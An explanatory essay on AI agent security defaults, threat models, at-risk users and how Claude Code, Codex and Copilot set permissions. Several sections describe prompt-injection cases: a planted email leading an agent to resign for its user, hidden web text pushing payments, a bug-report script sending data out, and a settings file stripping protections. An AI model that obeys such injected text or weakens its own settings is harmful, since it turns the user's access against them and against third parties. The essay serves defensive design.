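# Can one set of safety defaults serve AI agent users who face different threats?

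## What are a threat model and a default?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, such as reading a mailbox, editing files, filling in a web form or running code. Agent products have settings that limit what the agent may read, change and send. Each setting has a default, which is the value that applies when nobody chooses another. Users differ widely in who might attack them and how much harm an attack would do, yet two people who install the same product usually start from the same defaults. Developers must therefore decide how strict the defaults should be and whether a single set can serve everyone. Makers of phones, browsers and home routers faced versions of this problem long before agents existed. The problem concerns security and permission settings, which protect users and the people around them from theft, fraud and damage, and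 does not include rules about what a model may say.

### Agents and prompt injection

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user by operating external tools. This includes chat assistants connected to someone's calendar, browsing agents that click through websites, and coding agents that write and run programs.

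A setting can lead to more harm in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can act. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person has to act on it before it affects anything outside the conversation. An agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card can make the same mistake and send a message or complete a purchase before anyone checks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the possible damage grows with the permissions the user has granted. Some of that damage needs no attacker, since an agent can misread a harmless request and delete the wrong folder. One common way to limit the damage is a sandbox, a technical boundary on the files, programs and networks an agent can reach.

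Agent developers worry most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the text as an order, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI had trained a second model to find such attacks and used the results to strengthen the agent.

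The weakness comes from how language models read text. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the user's request and the web page or email are combined into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model cannot reliably tell which part came from whom. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, suggests treating such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged attacker tricks into making a request on the attacker's behalf. Ordinary access controls do little against this, because the agent has the user's permission to send email.

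Developers can make these attacks rarer and more expensive, but OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Attackers have started to use the technique. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

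Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could have written. An email agent often has all three capabilities, because a stranger can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the agent can forward them. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. For example, the agent could read mail only from known senders, so that it never reads a stranger's instructions, or write only to approved addresses, so that it can't send the data to the attacker. Each restriction also removes something the user might have wanted.

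The trifecta makes data theft possible, but theft is not the only danger. The resignation letter required untrusted content and the power to act, but no private data. An attacker also doesn't need private data to delete someone's files or post under their name.

Vendors fixed nearly all the published cases that Willison lists, mostly by closing the channel through which data could leave. They cannot do that for a user who connects tools from several makers, so that user's safety depends a good deal on how they have set up the agent.

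### Three users and their threat models

A threat model describes what a person has to protect (the asset), who might attack it (the adversary), how (the means), and what harm would result (the loss). *Your Security Plan*, from the digital-rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), turns the idea into questions for a lay reader: What do I want to protect, and from whom? How bad are the consequences if I fail, and how likely is it that I will need the protection? How much trouble am I willing to go through? Who are my allies? A shorter version, EFF's *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), adds impersonation to the list of threats. Impersonation is relevant to agents because a hijacked agent writes from the user's own account.

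The answers can differ a lot between people who use the same product. Take three invented users.

The first is a hobby programmer who builds small games in the evenings with a coding agent. Her assets are her code, most of which is public, and the passwords and access keys on her laptop. Her adversaries are criminals who aren't after her in particular, but leave malicious instructions in public places for any agent to pick up. Their means would be a bug report, a web page or the documentation of a free library. If an attack succeeds, she might lose a key, face a bill from a cloud provider and spend a weekend cleaning up. The attack would also harm other people if it slipped malicious code into a library that she publishes and they install. This is spillover harm, which is harm that one user's insecure setting causes to other people.

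The second is a hospital administrator who uses an agent for rosters, correspondence and supplier invoices. He also configures the agent for the whole organisation, so his choices apply to several hundred colleagues. The assets are patient records and the authority to pay suppliers. The likely adversaries are extortion gangs and invoice fraudsters, perhaps also a curious employee, and an attack could be as simple as a PDF invoice with a line of hidden text. A loss could mean disclosed medical histories, misdirected payments or delayed care, and most of the harm would fall on patients, who had no say in the settings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as able to automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". Drafting a roster may fit that description, but anything involving patient records does not.

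The third is an investigative journalist looking into corruption. Her most valuable asset is the identity of her sources, followed by unpublished documents. Her adversaries are the people she writes about, who may have money, lawyers, hired hackers or a government agency behind them. They can afford an attack designed just for her, such as a fake tip with an attachment that hijacks her agent. She can't protect herself by ignoring mail from strangers, because she gets stories that way. If an attack exposes a source, that person may lose a job or go to prison, and the exposure can't be undone.

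Even within one profession, advice about agents depends on the threat model. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that advises reporters on digital security, acknowledges that agents are attractive for automating research and monitoring a beat, but tells journalists to avoid them on any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. It says journalists with a lower-risk profile can use agents that follow good security practice.

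### Exposure and tolerance

Two properties of a user are easy to run together. Adversary exposure is how likely a person is to be attacked, and by how capable an attacker. Risk tolerance is how much expected harm a person accepts in return for convenience or capability. Expected harm is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the loss it would cause:

expected harm = probability of a successful attack × loss

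Adversary exposure affects the probability, and the user's assets and circumstances largely determine the loss. Risk tolerance is how much of the amount on the left-hand side the person will accept, and it is not a factor on the right. An at-risk user is someone whose work, identity or relationships make an attack more likely or more harmful, regardless of how much risk that person accepts.

EFF calls the assessment of risk "both a personal and a subjective process". Some people find a threat unacceptable no matter how unlikely it is, while others disregard a high risk because they do not see it as a problem. The hobby programmer has little exposure and tolerates a lot of risk, while the hospital administrator has considerable exposure and tolerates little risk because he is responsible for other people's medical records.

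The journalist may be high on both. Suppose she has 40,000 leaked pages to get through before a rival publishes, and has taken bigger risks for a story than having her mailbox stolen. She might knowingly give an agent broad access and leave it running overnight. A developer could wrongly infer from her settings alone that she has little to lose, or from her profession alone that she wants every restriction available. Her tolerance for risk also covers only her own losses, while her source, who might go to prison, has not agreed to the risk.

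### One setting, several designs

The network access setting illustrates what developers can do about such differences. It controls whether an agent, and the programs it runs, can reach the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes an attack that could affect someone like the hobby programmer. She asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. The report contains a short script and a request to run it. The agent runs the script, which sends the message attached to her latest code change to the attacker's server. With network access off, the script could not have sent anything, but the agent also could not have looked up documentation or downloaded a library it needed.

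A developer can arrange this one setting in quite different ways:

| Term | Meaning | Applied to network access |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The setting that applies when nobody chooses another | Access is off when the user first opens the agent, and stays off until someone changes it |
| Opt-out protection | On until the user declines it | A block on network access applies from the start, and the user can lift it |
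| Opt-in protection | Off until the user chooses it | The agent can reach any site until the user turns a block on |
| Floor | A protection that the user cannot switch off | The agent can never contact known malicious sites, whatever the user chooses |
| Active choice | No default; the user must choose before going on | The agent does no work until the user picks "off", "approved sites" or "everything" |
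| Hardened mode | An optional bundle of strict settings that gives up features for protection | One switch cuts live network access along with file downloads and connected apps |

"Opt-in" and "opt-out" can be confusing because people apply them to both features and protections. For example, when Codex runs on a user's own machine, OpenAI keeps network access off unless the user enables it in the configuration. This makes network access an opt-in feature and the block on it an opt-out protection. In the table, the terms always refer to the protection.

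Whether a setting is a floor depends on who is using the product. If the hospital administrator can lock network access to "off" for all staff, the setting is a floor for his colleagues but a default for a home user, who can change it. A hardened mode applies only when someone chooses to turn it on. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI says that most users do not need it and that some may be comfortable with the risks of network features.

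A developer can also postpone the decision with a permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve one action, such as connecting to a particular site, before taking it. Many routine prompts cause approval fatigue, in which the user gives less attention to each one. Some products therefore use an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

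### Two principles that pull apart

Computer security has had a standard answer to how strict a default should be since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access except under specified conditions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

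The argument for the principle is that it makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only on explicit permission, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices. A mistake in a system that allows everything except what a list forbids lets something through, and in normal use that can go unnoticed for a long time. For agents, the principle favours network access that is off by default, with approved sites added one at a time.

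Psychological acceptability, another of the eight principles, requires an interface so easy to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The protection should also match the user's idea of what needs protecting, because people make errors when they have to translate their needs into unfamiliar rules.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives an example of how hard it is to achieve that match with one rule for everybody. An agent might be allowed to send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would hinder a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would still let the agent share the details of a traveller who never wants them shared.

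A default can satisfy the first principle and fail the second. Suppose the hobby programmer's agent starts with no network access and fails to download three libraries. She could approve sites individually in the settings, but she does not know which ones the agent will need next, so she selects "everything" and never returns to that page. Her agent is now less protected than it would have been under a looser default that allowed only the common library sites. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that people tend not to adopt overly burdensome protections, or disable them. Michael and Roesner similarly note that users who face too many permission prompts often grant more than they should.

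Users notice the refusals that fail-safe defaults produce, which helps developers find mistakes but also annoys users. A default that is too loose annoys nobody until an attack succeeds, and perhaps not even then if the theft stays hidden. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear far more about defaults that are too strict than about ones that are too loose. The journalist might accept the block that led the programmer to choose "everything", at least on the laptop that holds her sources' names. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and they did not say which should give way when two conflict.

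## How much do the users of AI agents differ?

The hobby programmer, the hospital administrator and the journalist are fictional, so they can't show how much real users differ. Most of the evidence on exposure comes from research on at-risk users, which began well before AI agents existed. The evidence on risk tolerance is newer, and nearly all of it is about programmers who use coding agents.

### What puts a person at risk

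Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed 85 papers on people who face unusual threats to their security, privacy or safety online. The papers covered 31 categories of people, from children and refugees to journalists and emergency-room staff. Across them, the reviewers found ten circumstances that make an attack more likely or more harmful:

| Where the risk comes from | Risk factor | Example from the research |
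|---|---|---|
| Society | Legal or political | Sudan's government shut off mobile data in 2019 to hamper activists |
| Society | Oppression or stigmatization | Attackers threaten to "out" transgender people |
| Society | Social expectations and norms | Families in South Asia expect women to share their phones |
| Relationships | Relationship with the attacker | An abusive partner installs spyware |
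| Relationships | Reliance on a third party | Older adults give their passwords to a caregiver |
| Relationships | Access to other at-risk users | Attackers go after journalists to reach their sources |
| Personal circumstances | Prominence | National political campaigns attract more focused attacks than local ones |
| Personal circumstances | Too little money or time | Emergency-room staff reuse passwords because patients can't wait |
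| Personal circumstances | Underserved accessibility needs | Refugees who are still learning English struggle to tell scam calls from real ones |
| Personal circumstances | Access to a sensitive resource | Executives can approve wire transfers |

Most of the societal and personal factors expose a whole group to anyone looking for victims. Prominence and the relationship factors tend to expose someone to an attacker who targets them in particular and keeps trying. The factors also combine. All campaign workers have access to sensitive material, but a prominent politician is more likely to face an attack designed to get it. A lack of time or money makes every other threat harder to handle, because the person can't pay for protection or recover quickly.

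Of the ten factors on this list, the hospital administrator has access to a sensitive resource and probably too little time. The journalist has sensitive documents and sources who are at risk, and may face a hostile government. The hobby programmer may have none of the ten, at least until one of her libraries becomes popular and attackers see her account as a way to reach the people who install it.

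Warford and colleagues classify risks but do not count the people who face them, and the papers they reviewed focus heavily on Western countries, especially the United States. At-risk users are probably not rare, however. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) reports that nearly one in three women and one in six men experience abuse by a partner at some point in their lives.

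A lifetime figure overstates how many people are in danger at any one moment, but people can become at risk at any time. In *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*, Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues draw on more than nine years of work at Google and give everyday examples, such as a relationship turning abusive, a post going viral or someone losing a job. The person may not notice that the risk has changed until an attack is under way, and until then they keep their old settings.

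### How at-risk users protect themselves

Much of what at-risk users do to protect themselves has little to do with settings. In their review, Warford and colleagues found that these users often turn to other people, for example by asking a relative for help or checking a stranger's identity through a mutual acquaintance. Many distance themselves from technology, which can include censoring their posts, deleting accounts or abandoning a phone. They also use technical measures such as encrypted messaging, privacy settings and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Most of the populations in the review distanced themselves from technology in some way, but strong authentication was rare.

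Freedom of the Press Foundation also warns journalists with highly sensitive material against using agents. It gives similar advice about the AI features built into operating systems, such as Apple Intelligence, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. A reporter can decline to install an agent, but these features increasingly come with the device, and the foundation warns that turning off Gemini on Android is hard. It tells reporters who do use agents never to give them access to private information that they wouldn't want a service provider to see. Someone might get that information from the provider, which defences against prompt injection can't prevent.

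The journalist investigating corruption may therefore be better off not using an agent at all. Under the same rule, a colleague who reviews restaurants would lose a useful research tool and gain little.

At-risk users also face obstacles when they try to protect themselves. Other needs often come first. People experiencing homelessness, for example, use public Wi-Fi they distrust because they need it to apply for housing. One human rights activist asked, "Should I spend half a day figuring out digital security, or do work?" Nearly all the populations Warford and colleagues looked at knew less about digital safety than they needed to. Product designers also make assumptions that fail for these users, such as that each device has only one user, or that everyone has a working phone and can remember a long password. Warford and colleagues recommend that developers choose easy-to-understand defaults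 with such users in mind.

### When one user's protection exposes another

Some at-risk users need opposite protections, so developers can't help them all by making every default stricter. Levy and Schneier show this with what they call intimate threats, in which one member of a close relationship violates the privacy of another. The attacker may be a partner, parent, child, friend or carer, and the motive can be anything from concern to a wish for control. Security researchers have paid these threats little attention. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that listed 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but domestic abusers were almost entirely absent.

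Protections that work against strangers often fail against a partner. A partner can answer common security questions, such as the name of the user's first pet, and can pick up the user's phone and read a login code from the locked screen. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the fingerprint reader while he slept.

Account recovery shows how needs can conflict. Users who lose their password must prove who they are in some other way, and the service has to decide what counts as proof. A contributor to IDPro, a professional body for digital-identity specialists, describes logging in every year to an online portal that held his family's shares. He could never remember the password, but the portal let him in if he gave his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. It did not make him reset the password or notify the account holder.

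This was convenient for his family. It would also help an older person with memory problems whose daughter manages the account. But if a woman has left an abusive husband, he could get into her account the same way.

Suppose the service now requires a code sent to a phone. This keeps out the ex-husband if he no longer has access to her phone, but it does little for a woman who still lives with her abuser. It also locks out someone who couldn't pay the phone bill that month. Stricter account recovery therefore protects some at-risk users but shuts others out. Both outcomes are more serious with an agent, because its account may also give access to the user's connected mailbox and files.

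Activity history creates a similar conflict. *Account Security Interfaces* (Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) analysed 28 transcripts from a New York clinic that helps survivors of partner violence with digital abuse. Survivors and the clinic's consultants relied on lists of logged-in devices and recent activity to work out whether an abuser had got into an account. On all four services tested (Google, Apple, Facebook and WhatsApp), an attacker with little technical skill could hide a login or make it look like the victim's own. Even so, the consultants would have struggled without these records.

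An abuser can use the same kind of record to monitor a partner. Matthews and colleagues compare two people who need to remove browsing history. Someone whose partner checks the browser may want to delete single entries, because an empty history would look suspicious. An activist facing arrest needs to delete everything at once. Chrome offers both controls, but every extra option makes the interface harder to use for everyone.

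An agent's activity log could pose a harder version of this problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 57.9% of the software practitioners they surveyed about agent permissions wanted a persistent record of what the agent had done. The hospital administrator would want one too, since it could show him which patient records a hijacked agent had opened. But the log might also show an abusive husband that his wife had asked her agent to find a divorce lawyer. If the developer makes the log a floor, so that nobody can delete it, the hospital is safer but the wife is in more danger. If users can delete entries, she can remove that request, but an intruder can also remove the evidence of a theft.

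Adding an option does not always help, because using it can be dangerous. When a victim suddenly cuts off an abuser's access, the abuser may notice and become more violent, which Levy and Schneier call the "blank slate" problem. In their example, Apple's messaging app told the other person when a user stopped sharing their location. For this reason, advocates for victims sometimes advise leaving the abuser's digital access in place.

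An opt-in protection may therefore be useless to someone who would be at risk if she were seen turning it on. If the protection is on for everyone from the start, having it on reveals nothing about her. Levy and Schneier argue for careful defaults partly for this reason and partly because of past failures such as Google Buzz, a social network launched in 2010. Buzz automatically created a circle of friends for each new user from their most frequent email and chat contacts, which put some survivors of abuse in physical danger.

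### What users let their agents do

Risk tolerance is harder to observe than exposure, because a person's settings show what they chose but not how much harm they were prepared to accept. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default but could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

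More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The rise in auto-approval could reflect preference, skill or fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges that preference may explain some of it, because everyone started with manual approval and some users may have been slow to switch to the setting they wanted. If so, the first weeks of data reflect the default more than users' preferences.

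Anthropic puts more weight on skill. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions somewhat supports this explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

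Users' reasons for interrupting, however, have little to do with security. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next (17%) was that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. A programmer who is good at noticing that the agent is fixing the wrong bug may still miss a hidden instruction to send a file to a stranger.

Fatigue could also explain the rise in auto-approval, because users who are tired of prompts and users who trust the agent end up with the same setting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

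Part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect which users reach high session counts rather than a change in anyone's behavior. Anthropic's data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

For these reasons, the figures are weak evidence that experience makes people accept more risk. They are better evidence that users vary, since even the most experienced group used full auto-approval in fewer than half of its sessions. But a percentage of sessions can't show whether some people always auto-approve and others never do, or most people do it sometimes.

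### What practitioners will and will not permit

Salerno and colleagues asked users directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the results to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Attitude | Request or situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
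| More likely to grant | The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
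| Would never grant | Full administrative control of the machine | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deleting files | 23.4% |

Practitioners agree most about read-only access, so a default that allows it would annoy few of them. Such access can still be harmful if the agent can also reach the internet. Opinions are much more divided on sensitive data, which about six in ten would never share and the rest did not rule out sharing. Opinions on email are similarly divided. A ban on email access would suit most of these programmers but make an email assistant useless.

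Users also differ in how they handle permission requests. Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim. About a fifth (20.6%) approve by default, and a similar share (22.4%) refuse to give blanket permission because they want the agent to ask every time. Removing most permission prompts would please the users who approve by default but alarm those who want to be asked every time.

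These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may be less careful than they say. The sample also contains only software practitioners, who can often check an agent's work by running the code. An administrator who has asked an agent to summarise a patient's history can't check the summary that way. Anthropic similarly suggests, in discussing its own data, that users may be slower to stop approving each action in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

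### The same person on a different task

Individual users also behave differently from task to task. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful about permission requests at work than on personal projects, and 70.1% said they watched the agent more closely when the work was important or risky. One interviewee was happy to let an agent write unit tests (small automatic checks on code) with little supervision as long as it stayed inside one folder. Another, who normally thought about where their code was sent, said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

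Some of this variation reflects differences in the risk people face rather than in how much risk they tolerate. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, where an attack is less likely to succeed and would do less damage. Because the expected harm is lower there, a person can pay less attention without accepting more risk than before. The deadline doesn't make the code safer, but it makes the agent's speed more valuable, so the person accepts more risk to get it.

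That may be a sensible trade-off or a lapse the person later regrets. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or time pressure, so a product that predicts a user's preferences from past clicks could get them wrong.

People may also supervise agents less on difficult work than they intend to. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A complex task isn't necessarily a risky one, and the figures are estimates by Claude that probably overstate human involvement. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows.

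Permissions can also be broader than the task the user intends. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed. More than half of the survey respondents (56.1%) asked for finer control over what an agent may do or access, and one interviewee suggested separate permission settings for each project.

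## Which defaults do AI agents ship with, and who sets them?

The companies that make coding agents disagree about starting settings, much as the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an automatic reviewer decides on most actions by default. OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox with no network access and asks the user before it does anything outside the sandbox. GitHub Copilot's starting settings can depend on an administrator, who configures the agent for an organisation.

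### Three coding agents compared

The settings below come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and an October announcement by GitHub (2026). The companies revise them often, so each column has a date.

| | Claude Code (December 2026) | Codex on the user's own machine (June 2026) | GitHub Copilot in organisations (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto mode, with an automatic reviewer | Sandbox, with the user approving exceptions | The administrator's choice, or manual approval if that mode is unavailable or banned |
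| What runs without asking | Almost anything the reviewer does not block | Reading files, and making edits and running commands in the project folder | In "assisted" mode, requests that a model classifies as clearly safe |
| Network access | Available, subject to the reviewer | Off for commands; web searches use a stored index | Copilot can ask for permission to open a web address |
| What remains in the loosest mode | A few prompts, such as those for tools the organisation has set to "ask" | No sandbox and no approvals | Administrators can block this mode |
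| Who can change the mode | The user; an administrator can set the starting mode or disable auto mode | The user; an administrator can restrict who or what reviews approvals | The user, among the modes the administrator permits |

Suppose the hobby programmer gives each agent the bug report that contains a malicious script. Codex can run the script without asking her, but the script can't send anything to the attacker unless she approves network access. Claude Code runs the script only if the automatic reviewer approves it. If Copilot is set to manual approval, it asks her before running the script, and she has to recognise the danger herself.

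Codex's block works even if nobody detects the attack, but the user has to approve harmless downloads too. Claude Code interrupts the user less, but the user's safety depends more on how well the model and the reviewer detect attacks.

OpenAI also bases Codex's recommended setting on the folder the user opens. If the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, Codex recommends a mode that allows edits. Otherwise it recommends read-only access. The recommendation reflects how hard a mistake would be to undo and requires no information about the user. It doesn't help much against theft, since version control can't make a leaked password secret again.

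Someone who works alone can turn off almost all of these protections. Codex has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in the option's full name but also gave it the short alias "yolo". Claude Code's loosest mode still asks before deleting certain critical folders, but users can turn off that prompt too.

Under the strictest rule in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The rule protects users from the agent's mistakes and an attacker's instructions, but they can still send the material by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

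Codex can export a log of the agent's actions and who approved them, but this is off by default. The hospital administrator would have to turn it on before an attack for the log to help him.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally required users to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but acknowledged that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Some users had responded by turning off permission checks altogether. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, intended as a middle path, which developers had to enable before they could select it.

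| When | Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise plan and API |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Manual approval | Manual approval |
| From March 2026 | Manual approval; auto mode optional, starting with the Team plan | Manual approval; auto mode optional soon afterwards |
| From August 14, 2026 | Auto mode | Manual approval; auto mode optional |
| From version 2.1.283 | Auto mode | Auto mode |

The API lets other software use Anthropic's models. Customers who used Claude Code through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock also kept manual approval in August. The last row applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

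When Anthropic launched auto mode, it recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Five months later, it made the mode a default, after tests in which the reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers did. It still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

In August, users who had never picked a mode got a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Some users who had picked a different mode saw a single prompt asking whether to switch. Any default a Team administrator had set for the organisation stayed in place.

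Anthropic said it kept auto mode optional for enterprise and API customers to give their administrators time to review the change. This assumes a large organisation has someone who will read the announcement and can judge whether the new mode fits its rules. It also assumes individuals don't need the extra time, because they can read a notice and press a key to switch back.

There is a good argument for treating the groups differently. Anthropic warned at launch that auto mode's reviewer might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment. A hospital administrator may need to write rules about patient records before several hundred colleagues start using auto mode, while a hobby programmer has only their own laptop to configure.

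But a subscription plan is a poor measure of the threats a user faces. If the journalist had a Pro plan and had never chosen a mode, she got auto mode on the same day as the hobby programmer. Anthropic recommends manual approval for "sensitive work", which is most of what she does, but she would have to know this and switch. A small clinic on the Team plan would also have got auto mode that day unless someone there had already chosen another default.

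Anthropic's tests suggest that auto mode is safer than manual approval. If so, the split left enterprise users with the weaker protection for longer. But if auto mode has weaknesses that the tests missed, individual users and small teams were exposed to them first. A few weeks of review would probably not have revealed such weaknesses, but it could have revealed conflicts with an organisation's own rules.

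On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Its published test data cover only Claude Code. An agent that handles correspondence can make mistakes that a coding agent usually doesn't, such as sending a confidential letter to the wrong person, and the coding results are weak evidence that the reviewer would catch them.

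### Who can override whom

Four parties can influence an agent's settings. The developer chooses the defaults and any minimum protections, the administrator sets limits for an organisation, and the user chooses within those limits. A software project's maintainers can also include a settings file with the code, so that everyone working on the project gets the same configuration.

The project file is the riskiest of these sources because the user may not know who wrote it. Suppose the hobby programmer downloads a free game library whose settings file turns network access on and approvals off. If her agent applied these settings, whoever wrote the file could remove her protections just by getting her to open the folder. Ordinary software would read and apply the settings, so the attacker wouldn't need to trick the language model.

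A project file that makes the settings stricter is much less dangerous. The worst it can do is get in her way, and she will notice that. A sensible rule is therefore that a project file may tighten a user's settings but never loosen them:

allowed actions = administrator's limits ∩ user's settings ∩ project file's settings

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on every list to be allowed. If the user hasn't chosen any settings, the developer's default applies instead. For example, if the administrator allows only approved sites, and the user and the project file allow all sites, the agent can reach only approved sites. If the project file allows no sites, the agent can't reach any.

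Under this rule, a project that needs network access can't turn it on for its contributors, so each of them has to do it themselves. Some will turn on more than the project needs, as the programmer did when she selected "everything".

The agent may also be able to edit settings files. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection could make it weaken its own settings, so that the next session starts with fewer protections. OpenAI guards against this by making Codex's settings folder inside the project read-only, even when the agent can edit the files around it. Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user says she trusts the project folder, but she then has to judge a folder she may have just downloaded.

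Administrators' limits work similarly. GitHub lets an enterprise block the mode that approves everything while keeping the assisted mode, in which a model approves clearly safe requests. If the administrator picks a starting mode that the enterprise's policy prohibits, the session starts with manual approval. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since conflicting settings lead to the stricter result. In Codex, an administrator's network rules can restrict traffic, but they can't open the network when the sandbox keeps it closed.

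Developers sometimes override the user as well. For example, a Claude Code user may have written a rule that allows any Python command. Because a Python program can do almost anything, this rule would let dangerous commands skip the automatic reviewer. Anthropic therefore suspends such broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves that mode. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode.

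### When an administrator does nothing

Administrators also leave many settings unconfigured, so the developer has to decide how the product treats them. GitHub changed its rule for Copilot in less than a year.

A large company's enterprise account on GitHub can contain several organisations, each with its own administrators. In November 2025, if the enterprise had not configured a policy for a feature, its organisations could not enable that feature. GitHub said this kept policies restricted unless an enterprise administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them.

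GitHub made a different choice that month for agent mode, in which Copilot carries out tasks inside a code editor. All users already had agent mode, so GitHub (2025) set the new policy to "Enabled" to avoid disrupting their work. Both decisions were conservative, in that GitHub kept access restricted in the first case and avoided taking away an existing feature in the second.

GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* announced in February 2026 that individual users would get new models without having to visit a settings page. Business administrators still had to turn on each new model until that summer, when GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced that new models would become available unless an administrator declined. GitHub gave administrators 28 days to decide before the policy took effect on August 26, and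 rolled it out gradually until September 1.

GitHub kept some models off regardless of this policy. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists previews, open-weight models (which anyone can download) such as DeepSeek and Kimi, and models that GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover. GitHub also excludes models that don't meet an enterprise's restrictions on where data may be stored or on compliance with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. When Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model, came to Copilot in November, GitHub (2026) left it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, because the model requires data retention by default.

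These exceptions suggest that GitHub treats giving customers a newer tool differently from letting another company keep their data. That retention may breach a contract or a privacy rule, and turning the model off later doesn't bring the data back. An administrator can switch off an unwanted ordinary model with less lasting harm, although someone may already have used it on confidential code.

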